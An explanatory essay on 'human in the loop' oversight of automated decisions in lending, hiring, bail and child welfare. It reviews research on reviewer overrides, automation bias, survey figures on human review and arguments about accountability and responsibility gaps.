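# Keeping people in high-stakes AI decisions: the arguments and the evidence

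## What does it mean to keep a person in an automated decision?

Employers, banks, universities and hospitals use software to score, rank and sort people. Some of it is statistical, such as a credit model that learns from past loans which applicants tended to repay. Newer tools use language models, which can read a CV or an interview transcript and write a summary. Companies and regulators commonly promise that the software will only assist and that a person will make the final decision. This promise is usually called "human in the loop", but people use the phrase for quite different arrangements, and the arguments for and against it depend a good deal on which arrangement they mean.

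An imaginary loan application shows the range. A self-employed decorator asks a bank for £15,000 to buy a van. The bank gathers two years of tax returns and details of existing debts and past repayments. A model turns this data into a score, an estimated 9% chance of default. Under the bank's policy, the recommendation is to approve applications below 5%, decline those above 12%, and refer the rest to a loan officer. The bank then makes its decision, and the decorator can appeal a refusal.

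### Where a person can stand

Before the decorator applied, staff at the bank had picked the data, chosen what the model would predict (default, rather than profit or hardship) and set the cut-offs at 5% and 12%. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the existing term "human-in-command" for people who determine how a system works at this high level. They never open the decorator's file, but if they lowered the upper cut-off from 12% to 8%, the bank would refuse the decorator and everyone else who scores 9%.

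The bank could instead have a loan officer approve every case. The officer would then be a *human in the loop* in the strict sense, a person who must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. A *reviewer* is anyone who sees the system's output and can accept or change it, such as a loan officer, a recruiter, an admissions officer or a clinician.

Under the policy described above, the officer handles only the referred cases. Everyone below 5% or above 12% gets *full automation*, meaning that the output takes effect without a person deciding on the individual case. This saves a lot of labour, but it relies on the score to pick out the cases that need a person. An applicant at 13% may have more to explain than the decorator at 9%, but only the decorator's case goes to an officer.

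Another employee might monitor the system as a whole, following approval rates, defaults and complaints, with the power to stop the model or have it changed. Engineers call this a human *on* the loop. This role is better suited to spotting patterns than to helping individuals. The employee may notice in March that refusals of self-employed people have doubled, but the decorator was refused in January.

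Finally, a person can hear appeals. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws and guidance documents, twelve of which explicitly give people a right to human intervention after a fully automated decision. Green objects that this puts the work of seeking review on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know the right exists or have the means to use it.

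A bank can advertise human oversight whether it fills all of these positions or only one. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) stresses how many roles lawmakers might expect the person to play, and argues that lawmakers should regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine instead of carelessly adding a person to it. Some financial regulators seem to be moving the same way. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have suggested that maintaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. That would presumably put more emphasis on the people who set the rules and monitor the results.

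### Who in effect decides

An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation. *Discretion* is the authority to decide a case on grounds that no rule or model has fixed in advance. They often go together, but either can exist without the other. A bank that lets its officers override only for listed reasons, such as a mistyped income, gives them no discretion. If it instead sends them borderline cases without a recommendation, they have discretion but nothing to override.

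People have long disagreed about how much discretion decision-makers should have. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, argues that front-line officials must apply the same rules to everyone while also responding to each person's circumstances, and that doing more of one means doing less of the other. Automation shifts the balance towards the rules, and the human reviewer is supposed to restore some of the responsiveness.

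A formal right to override recommendations doesn't show that a reviewer exercises judgment. The decorator's loan officer, for example, might be allowed to overturn any recommendation but have forty files to clear in an hour, see the score before anything else, and have to justify overrides in writing but not agreements. The officer would then nearly always agree. But a low override rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is idle, because the model may be good.

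According to work by Sterz and others, cited by Chiodo and colleagues, an effective overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. A right to override gives the overseer part of the power to intervene but doesn't meet the other three conditions.

Chiodo and colleagues also offer a more exact test, taken from computability theory. They model the automated process as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause and put a question to an outside source, which here is the person. A question is a *real query* only if the machine could go on to produce more than one output after it. Stopping the machine altogether does not count as an output. Three arrangements follow:

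- *Trivial monitoring*: there are no real queries. The machine computes the same result whoever is sitting there, and the person can only let it through or halt it. (Formally, the machine defines a total function.)
- *Endpoint action*: there is exactly one real query, and the person's answer to it is the final output. (A many-one reduction.)
- *Involved interaction*: there is more than one real query, potentially with no limit set beforehand, and the work passes back and forth. (A Turing reduction that is not a many-one reduction.)

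An officer who can only block a payout is doing trivial monitoring. One who picks "approve" or "decline" at the end performs an endpoint action. One who asks the decorator for signed contracts, enters the expected income, reruns the model and then asks about something else is in an involved interaction. The classification helps identify some arrangements whose design gives the person no meaningful role, but it misses others. Chiodo and colleagues concede that a designer could add pointless questions ("What is 1+1?") and that auditors would struggle to verify how much a person contributes. The test also considers only the answers a person *could* give, so an officer who agrees every time still passes.

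AI can also influence a decision earlier, by shaping the information the reviewer sees. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that hiring decisions were theirs. One said his team made no "real decisions" with AI, but he also described using Google's Gemini to transcribe the opening conversation with the hiring manager and AI to help produce the interview questions and scoring rubrics. Another moved applicants forward "almost blindly" once an AI agent had passed them, but still felt in control because the bot followed her instructions. A third pasted AI summaries of interviews into the file for the hiring manager. Full transcripts were available, but people very rarely opened them.

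Surati and colleagues call the software an "invisible architect" of the decision. Their sample is small, they chose people who already used the tools, and interviews cannot show how many hires would have gone differently without the tools. Still, the interviews give good reason to doubt a recruiter's report of being in charge, even when it is sincere. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) reports that Colorado has taken a similar view of hiring, with rules that presume a score influenced the decision if the employer saw it.

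### What makes a decision high-stakes

Most automated decisions, such as film recommendations, don't need a human reviewer. The case for one gets stronger the more a decision affects a person, the harder it is to undo, and the more power the decision-maker has relative to that person.

The decorator may lose a season's work because of the bank's refusal. An appeal that succeeds in June doesn't bring back the jobs that went to somebody else in April. The decorator also doesn't know how the bank scores people and can't negotiate the cutoff.

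Hiring, credit, education and healthcare are the usual examples because they tend to have all of these features. A wrong decision can be hard to undo once a vacancy has been filled, a school year has started or a tumour has grown. Each field also controls access to other things, as when a job provides the income a lender requires. Each handles large numbers of people through fairly standard records, which makes software attractive, and each has a profession whose members used to make the judgment themselves. Courts, policing and welfare also qualify, and much of Green's evidence comes from them. The stakes vary within each field, and some healthcare software only schedules appointment reminders.

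### The arguments, and two kinds of claim

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment on CV screening, list flexibility and accountability among the common reasons for keeping people involved. Philosophers add a third, about moral capacity. In brief:

- Flexibility: a model learns from past cases, and a new applicant may differ from them in a way that no field on the form records. A person who talks to the applicant can notice the difference and act on it.
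- Accountability: a loan officer can answer a complaint and lose a job over a bad decision, and a model has nothing to lose. Take the officer away and a harm may follow for which nobody fairly carries the blame.
- Moral capacity: on this view, deciding about someone's life calls for empathy, mercy and a grasp of what refusal means to the person, and software has none of these. A decision made without them can wrong the applicant even when it is accurate.

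The counterargument is that reviewers often let the system's mistakes through (automation bias), and often make the decision worse when they depart from its advice. Review may then add cost and a false sense of safety, and leave a junior employee to take the blame for a system that somebody else chose.

These arguments mix two kinds of claim. The first is that involving a person improves outcomes, so that lenders refuse fewer good borrowers and doctors miss fewer tumours. Researchers can test this by comparing the system alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases, though this is harder for loans because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The second, which error rates can't refute, is that an applicant is entitled to a human decision whatever the outcome, much as a defendant is entitled to a hearing even when the evidence is overwhelming.

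The flexibility argument is about outcomes, while the argument from moral capacity is mostly about what the applicant is entitled to. The accountability argument involves both. Whether the threat of blame makes officers more careful can be measured. But if someone ought to answer to the applicant for the decision, that remains true even when it makes no one more careful.

The difference matters when the evidence shows that adding people makes decisions worse. Suppose the bank's model alone wrongly refuses 40 good borrowers in every 1,000, and adding loan officers raises that to 50. Better decisions are then no longer a reason to keep the officers. Someone who thinks applicants have a claim to a human decision can still defend keeping them, but has to explain why the claim is worth ten more wrong refusals. Scholars disagree about how far such a claim reaches. Green cites Aziz Huq as doubting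 a general right to a human decision, and Reuben Binns as holding the narrower position that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis.

Evidence that reviewers defer to the score is a problem for both kinds of argument, not only the one about outcomes. If the officer agrees with the score without reading the file, the decorator hasn't had a human decision in any meaningful sense.

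### How common human review is

Kyra Wilson, who led the CV-screening experiment, told the University of Washington's news service that in one survey 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they reject no one without human review. That is almost certainly a misreading of a 2024 survey of 948 business leaders by Resume Builder, a CV company. The experiment's paper cites this survey as finding that only 21% of companies reject applicants without review, which would leave roughly 80% that review every rejection. But the survey report, *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in the Hiring Process*, divides companies into three groups. AI rejected people without human review at every stage in 21% of companies and only at the first CV screening in another 50%, while 29% kept human oversight of all rejections. The 80% figure wrongly includes the 50% group, which makes human review look like the norm.

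Later surveys found similar results. Resume.org asked nearly 1,400 full-time workers similar questions in 2025. CPA Practice Advisor reports that, among companies using AI in hiring, 35% let it reject candidates at any stage, 39% let it do so only at CV screening, and 26% required human oversight of every rejection. HR Dive describes the 35% more loosely, as companies that reject "based on AI recommendations", which could include some where a person signs off. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a 2026 survey, 65% of employers said AI rejects some candidates before any human review, and 14% said it rejects more than half of them. All of these numbers come from companies in the CV business, which benefit when job seekers are anxious, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, none of the surveys supports the idea that a person looks at nearly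 every rejected application.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of the uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making. In about a quarter of those uses, people oversaw only "critical or ambiguous decisions". Of all uses, 2% were fully autonomous.

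The regulators' 2026 survey asked about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that 80% of firms have deployed agents and 2% give them a high degree of autonomy. About 100 firms completed the questionnaire. These surveys cover every use of AI in finance. An ordinary credit model isn't an agent, so a bank could truthfully report that its agents have little autonomy and still turn down loan applicants automatically.

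## Can people handle the cases a model was not built for?

Suppose the decorator spent four months of last year caring for a sick parent and so earned little, but has since signed contracts for most of next year's work. The bank's form has no box for either fact, so the model can't use them. A loan officer who phones can hear the explanation, ask to see the contracts and judge whether they look genuine. Economists call this *soft information*, meaning knowledge about a case that is hard to record as data.

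A person can also notice wrong data, such as an income of £3,400 that should read £34,000, and may react sooner to *distribution shift*, a change in the world that makes new cases unlike those in the model's training data. This happened to lenders when the pandemic closed businesses in 2020. If the flexibility argument is right, these abilities should lead to better decisions.

### Broken legs

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, gave the argument its best-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A sociologist has a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible person would then set the formula aside, because it leaves out broken legs, which are so rare that the data behind it contain few or none.

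Michael Lipsky made a related argument about public officials in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have discretion partly because their work is too varied for anyone to write complete instructions for it. He also thought they sometimes use this discretion badly, because heavy caseloads push them into shortcuts, including stereotypes about who deserves help.

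Meehl thought people should usually follow the formula. His book reviewed about twenty comparisons of clinicians with statistical methods, and the clinicians hardly ever did better. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust explained that this is partly because clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions like the broken leg, and so spoil more of its predictions than they fix. A real broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception because anyone can check it and it almost settles whether the professor goes out. An impression that someone "seemed evasive in the interview" is neither easy to check nor close to decisive. They allowed that clinicians might beat the formula if they overrode it more sparingly, but little research had tested this.

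### How accurate do overrides have to be?

Much of this dispute comes down to counting. Let p be the share of cases in which the system's output is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

p × c > (1 − p) × f

Say a lender has 10,000 applications and a model that gets 4% of them wrong. Its loan officers catch 30% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct outputs. They correct 120 of the 400 errors but create 192 new ones among the 9,600 correct outputs, so the total number of errors rises from 400 to 472.

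These officers aren't careless. They are fifteen times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. But right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so fifteen times isn't enough. To break even, they would have to bring f down to 1.25%. If the lender buys a better model that errs on only 1% of cases, the break-even point drops to about 0.3%. A distribution shift that makes the model much worse has the opposite effect. With c still at 30% and f at 2%:

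| Outputs that are wrong (p) | Errors corrected | Errors created | Change in total errors | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 198 | +168 | 0.3% |
| 4% | 120 | 192 | +72 | 1.25% |
| 20% | 600 | 160 | −440 | 7.5% |

So the same officers, with the same habits, can do harm in a normal year and a great deal of good in a crisis. A lender can also raise p on purpose by sending the officers only the cases where the model's prediction is uncertain.

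The calculation assumes only two possible outcomes, such as approve and decline, so changing a wrong answer always gives the right one. With more outcomes, a reviewer can replace one error with another, as when a doctor rightly rejects the software's diagnosis but makes a different wrong one. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the example, review reduces total harm only if the average corrected error would have done more than 1.6 times as much harm as the average new one (192 ÷ 120). That could easily be true where reviewers mostly catch missed child abuse and the new errors lead to some needless home visits. In other settings the new errors could be the more harmful ones, and the comparison leaves out the reviewers' salaries.

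### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures what happens when bail judges in a large American city override an algorithm's recommendations. The judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, that decision depends only on the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for something new, which the researchers call misconduct. The algorithm turns age, criminal record and current charges into risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. Judges can override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the city's 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

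Comparing the judges with the algorithm is harder than it sounds, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done at liberty. Judges also differ in how many people they are willing to release, and a stricter judge isn't necessarily a better predictor. Angelova and colleagues dealt with these problems as follows:

1. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the comparison was with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.
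2. They then needed to know how that 80% would behave if all of them went free. Defendants arrested at the same time and place came before one judge or another more or less by chance, so the judges faced similar people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their results come close to showing how the whole group behaves. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges and extended the line to 100%.
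3. They repeated this for a range of score cut-offs, to cover every judge's release rate.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the second figure is much less certain. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. If the city had released everybody, the rate would have been an estimated 14.7%, which implies that the people kept in jail were on average less risky than the people the judges released.

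The result is much the same when the researchers allow for judges having other priorities, such as preventing violence, by counting only new violent offences or weighting each kind of misconduct by its social cost. The algorithm was a deliberately simple points-based one. Against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rises to 95%.

The other 10% of judges beat the city's algorithm, so overrides can be useful. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify these judges exactly, so Angelova and colleagues compared likely high performers with the rest. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information in its scores in nearly the same way. Experience and political affiliation did not clearly differ between the groups, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

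The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, which did little to predict risk. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate showed no clear change.

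Meehl and Dawes would have predicted this for most of the judges, but it isn't a full test of the flexibility argument. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. Hearings were held by video link and usually lasted under five minutes, and the judges rarely questioned the defendant. They had extra facts on paper but little chance to find out anything new. A loan officer who spends an hour with the decorator might do better, but charm or irritating habits that have nothing to do with repayment could also sway the officer.

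### A hotline with faulty scores

Reviewers did better at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 to consult. A model computes it from county records to predict whether a child will end up in foster care or be reported again. For over a year, a software fault fed the model some wrong inputs, often zeros, so staff saw some wrong scores. Researchers could later work out the correct scores.

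De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to test whether staff followed the score blindly, and found that they did not. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and only around 30% of the others. These choices look sound, because after an investigation the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff seemed to respond less well when the score was too high. The tool flagged the cases it scored as riskiest, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

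The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the episode more cautiously in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The fault did not occur at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. Only 41 cases had a mistaken flag, too few for firm conclusions, but there are hints that the flag led staff to open unnecessary investigations. The reanalysis supported the earlier finding that staff caught dangerously low scores.

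Hotline staff were well placed to catch miscalculated scores. They heard the allegations and could look up the correct records on their own screens, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary built from the same faulty data would have nothing to check the score against. These percentages also do not give values for c and f, because a score can be miscalculated and still lead to the right decision, or be calculated correctly and lead to the wrong one.

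*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what staff at the same hotline did with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran everything in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper. On the corrected figures, automatic investigation would have covered 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

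These results show that staff limited a disparity that full automation would have introduced. They don't show that staff reduced an existing one, since the gap before the tool arrived was 7.8 points. The tool alone was right more often than the staff in the original analysis (51.0% against 46.5%), but less often with the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate.

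The accuracy figures have a deeper problem, which affects any attempt to count errors. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child was later taken from home or was reported again soon afterwards. Staff were often asking other questions, such as whether the child was in danger now and whether a visit would help. Cheng and colleagues observed one case in which a family had a score of 20, the maximum, because of its long history with public services. The caseworker didn't want to investigate because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. The model's prediction about that family may have been good, and the override corrected how the county was using it.

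Under the earlier arithmetic, a sensible override like that could still count as a spoiled output. This may be part of why the hotline staff look better than the bail judges. The judges were required by law to focus on exactly the outcome the algorithm predicted, so they had much less room to improve on its target.

Human discretion can also widen racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues contrast their findings with Alex Albright's study of bail in Kentucky, where judges departed from a risk tool's recommendations in ways that made decisions more unequal than the recommendations. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children.

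### When software can read the explanation

Some of what the hotline staff added was soft information only because the county had built its tool to work from database fields rather than written notes. One caseworker complained that the score ignored the allegation itself, even if the report said "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". A language model can read the notes containing that allegation, as well as the decorator's covering letter or the transcript of a conversation about last year's income.

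Language models also weaken the point about rare events. Meehl's formula had no term for broken legs because a statistician can't estimate an effect from a handful of cases. A language model is trained on a huge range of text, including plenty about what people with broken legs can and can't do, so it doesn't need past data on how often they go to the cinema.

This leaves fewer things that only a person can contribute. Somebody may still have to visit the home, or phone the firm that supposedly signed the contract. Some people will say things to a human that they wouldn't type into a form. But software can ask follow-up questions too, so an officer's ability to ask them is a weaker argument for human involvement than it used to be. It is less clear whether people have an advantage under distribution shift, when cases start to differ from the data a model was trained on. In the first month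 of a pandemic, a loan officer knows that something has changed, but a language model with access to the news can detect that too, and neither has data on how many restaurant owners will default.

But reading the explanation doesn't settle how much weight to give it. A language model that adjusts credit scores based on applicants' letters has its own c and f, and it could find too many broken legs, just as a clinician can. Applicants would also learn what to write. However, the lender can run the software on thousands of old files, with and without the letters, and count how often the adjustments help. Running the same test on loan officers would be slow and expensive.

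### Should reviewers have a limited number of exceptions?

If people override too often, one remedy is to give them a fixed allowance. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a caseworker should spend one. The caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, the caseworker sees how much better an override would be than the default decision, and either uses one or saves it. The best rule is to override only when today's gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. If V(τ, k) is the best total the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides left, the bar for acting now is

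V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

With two periods and one override left, the caseworker should override today only if the gain exceeds the average gain from an override in the final period, counting cases where the default is already best as zero. If that average is 5, the caseworker should override today for a gain of 6 but not for a gain of 4.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, doubling every gain does not change how often the caseworker should override. How often to override depends on the shape of the distribution. If most exceptions help a little and a few prevent a disaster, the caseworker should wait for those few. If all exceptions help about equally, waiting gains little, and the caseworker can use overrides earlier and more routinely.

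The model fits one part of the broken-leg problem, since it makes people save exceptions for cases that deserve them. But it assumes that the caseworker knows the gain from each override and that this gain is never negative, whereas Meehl and Dawes worried about people who misjudge that gain. In the model, overrides are limited because housing places and managers' patience are limited, and a larger allowance can never make things worse.

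Pokharel and colleagues also looked at records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgment rather than a scoring tool, so the researchers treated the usual pattern of placements as the default. When that pattern pointed to transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to place a household in an emergency shelter instead if people had recently moved out of transitional housing. They also departed from the pattern more often on Mondays, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The records suggest that people ration exceptions when places are scarce. But the caseworkers had no formal cap on exceptions, so the records can't show whether one would improve decisions.

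The earlier loan example illustrates what a cap on overrides could do. The officers made 312 overrides, of which 120 were right. If the lender allowed only 100, and the officers were no better at choosing among them, about 38 would be right and 62 wrong. Review would still add 24 errors, down from 72. For review to reduce errors, more than half of the 100 would have to be right, so the officers would need to be right more often when they are more confident. The bail study gives some reason to doubt that a cap would be enough. The better judges overrode about as often as the others but chose better cases to override, and a cap doesn't improve that skill.

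A cap on overrides would also be hard to defend to the decorator. Under the optimal rule, how strong a case must be depends on how many overrides remain and how much time is left, so an applicant with a good explanation might succeed one day and fail another. A cap that suits a normal year would also be too low in a year with many more errors. If the share of wrong outputs rose from 4% to 20%, as in the table, officers would use up their overrides when the model most needed correcting, unless somebody noticed in time and raised the cap.

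## Does a human decision-maker make someone answerable?

A bank might keep loan officers even if they create as many errors as they correct, so that somebody answers for each decision. An officer's name goes on the decorator's file, and a manager or a court can ask that officer what happened. Whether this helps the decorator depends on the kind of accountability it provides, because people use the word for at least four things.

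### What the decorator might want

The decorator may want reasons for the decision. The bank can give these without a loan officer if it records what lowered the score, such as two late payments and a poor income last year. It needs an officer to explain the decision only where the reasons were the officer's own. An officer who just followed the score has no further reasons to give. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the similar example of a doctor who uses an opaque diagnostic system and can't explain the diagnosis to the patient.

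The decorator may also want to challenge the refusal. That requires someone with the authority to review the decision and change it, though such a person is needed only for the cases that people contest. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), reviewers of some automated assessments in Australia lack this authority and can only order a new assessment, which the system again decides.

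Blame and liability are also distinct. A court can make a bank pay compensation without finding any one employee at fault. Moral blame usually requires a person who intended the harm, or who knew about it and could have prevented it. But that person could be the manager who set the cut-off at 12% rather than the officer who applied it.

Finally, an institution such as a regulator or a parliament can make the bank change its practices. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines this kind of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A regulator who suspects that the bank refuses too many self-employed people needs records of thousands of decisions and a senior manager who has to respond, since one officer's account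 of one file would help very little.

None of the four strictly requires a person on every case. Giving reasons comes closest, because if the bank wants decisions to rest on discretion or soft information, somebody has to exercise that discretion and be able to explain it. A responsible organisation with good records and a working appeal process could be enough for the other three.

### The responsibility gap

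Some philosophers doubt that the organisation can always take the blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its standard form:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator knows what a candle does, so an operator who burns down the house with one is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.
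3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules. Suppose a lift has adapted to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this from the original program.
4. Nobody had enough control over what the lift did, so blaming anybody would be unjust.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

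The result is a *responsibility gap*, a harm caused by a system for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

Matthias considers adding a human reviewer to software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. He rejects this remedy because the software is meant for places that have no expert, and nobody would need it if an expert came with every machine. His argument is weaker in hiring and lending, where recruiters and loan officers are available and employers use software largely to save staff time. Matthias also mentions that supervision can cost too much, but a bank that skips checks to save money can answer for that choice.

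The third step is also doubtful for many credit models. A bank can train a model, test it and leave it unchanged until the next version, so it knows roughly how often the model will be wrong, but not in which cases. Matthias thinks this isn't enough, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best possible performance doesn't guarantee against a particular error.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people can be responsible for harm they couldn't control or precisely predict. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that they can, using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car during the seizure or know when one would come, but most people would still hold the driver responsible for choosing to drive despite the risk. By the same reasoning, a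 bank that knows its model will wrongly refuse 40 good borrowers in every 1,000 is responsible for all 40 refusals. The chapter concedes that a gap in responsibility can remain where nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred.

This seems right for errors that a bank has measured or should have measured. But the argument depends on who chose to take the risk. In the chapter's examples, that person is the user, such as a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. In a bank, it is the executive who decided to deploy the model, and the loan officer may have had no say.

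Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that some harms will be nobody's fault. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Simpson and Müller see nothing morally wrong with a failure that nobody is to blame for, if society agreed in advance on a failure rate as low as the technology allows and the builders met it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people don't yet agree on what reasonable care with AI would be. This lack of agreement is a good reason to write standards, but it doesn't show that adding a reviewer would help.

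Courts can also award compensation without knowing exactly who caused a harm. Chiodo and colleagues cite British workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the worker's exposure, and Parliament soon let victims claim the full amount from any one employer. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat failures of people and AI working together in a similar way.

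### The reviewer as a place to put blame

A company can also assign responsibility to somebody who has very little power. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a human operator who instead protects the technology and the people behind it by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed how much cooling water was left in the reactor. The operators concluded from the available readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made things worse, but so did the designers of the control room and the managers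 who had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks.

Chiodo and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software spent about four seconds misclassifying the pedestrian and warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly human reaction time. They class the driver's role as trivial monitoring, because the driver could take over or stop the car but had no influence on how the software drove. The driver was partly to blame, having looked down for most of the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture, but only the driver faced criminal charges.

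A loan officer who sees only a probability of default is in a similar position. The officer can't tell whether the model has relied on something improper, but the officer's signature on the refusal makes it look as though the officer decided. Chiodo and colleagues would avoid holding such reviewers solely liable unless they were malicious or seriously negligent.

They also argue that blame is easiest to assign when the reviewer has little influence. When a person only picks "approve" or "decline" at the end, it is clear who did what. When the person and the system pass the work back and forth, the person has more influence, but it is hard to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. This is probably right about tracing causes, but an officer who asked for the decorator's contracts and reran the model can explain the decision much better than one who clicked "decline".

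### When the recommendation protects the reviewer

Reviewers can also shift blame onto the system. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this in about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013.

Court staff there rated defendants as low, moderate or high risk, and could tell the judge the rating when they phoned for a bail decision. In June 2011 a new law recommended "lenient bail" (release without having to post money) for everyone at low or moderate risk. It recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants then rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. If judges had treated the recommendation only as information about risk, the law should not have changed the decisions of those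 who already knew the ratings.

The new law also required staff to mention the rating, so some judges may have started hearing it for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright reconstructed the points behind the ratings, which judges didn't see:

1. A score of 13 counted as moderate and 14 as high. After the law, defendants just on the moderate side were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Before it, when there was no recommendation but the label still differed, the gap was 6.5 points. The difference, 6.2 points, is a first estimate of the recommendation's effect.
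2. At the border between low and moderate, the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).
3. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received it, so this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40%.

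Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low risk, but their rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 points.

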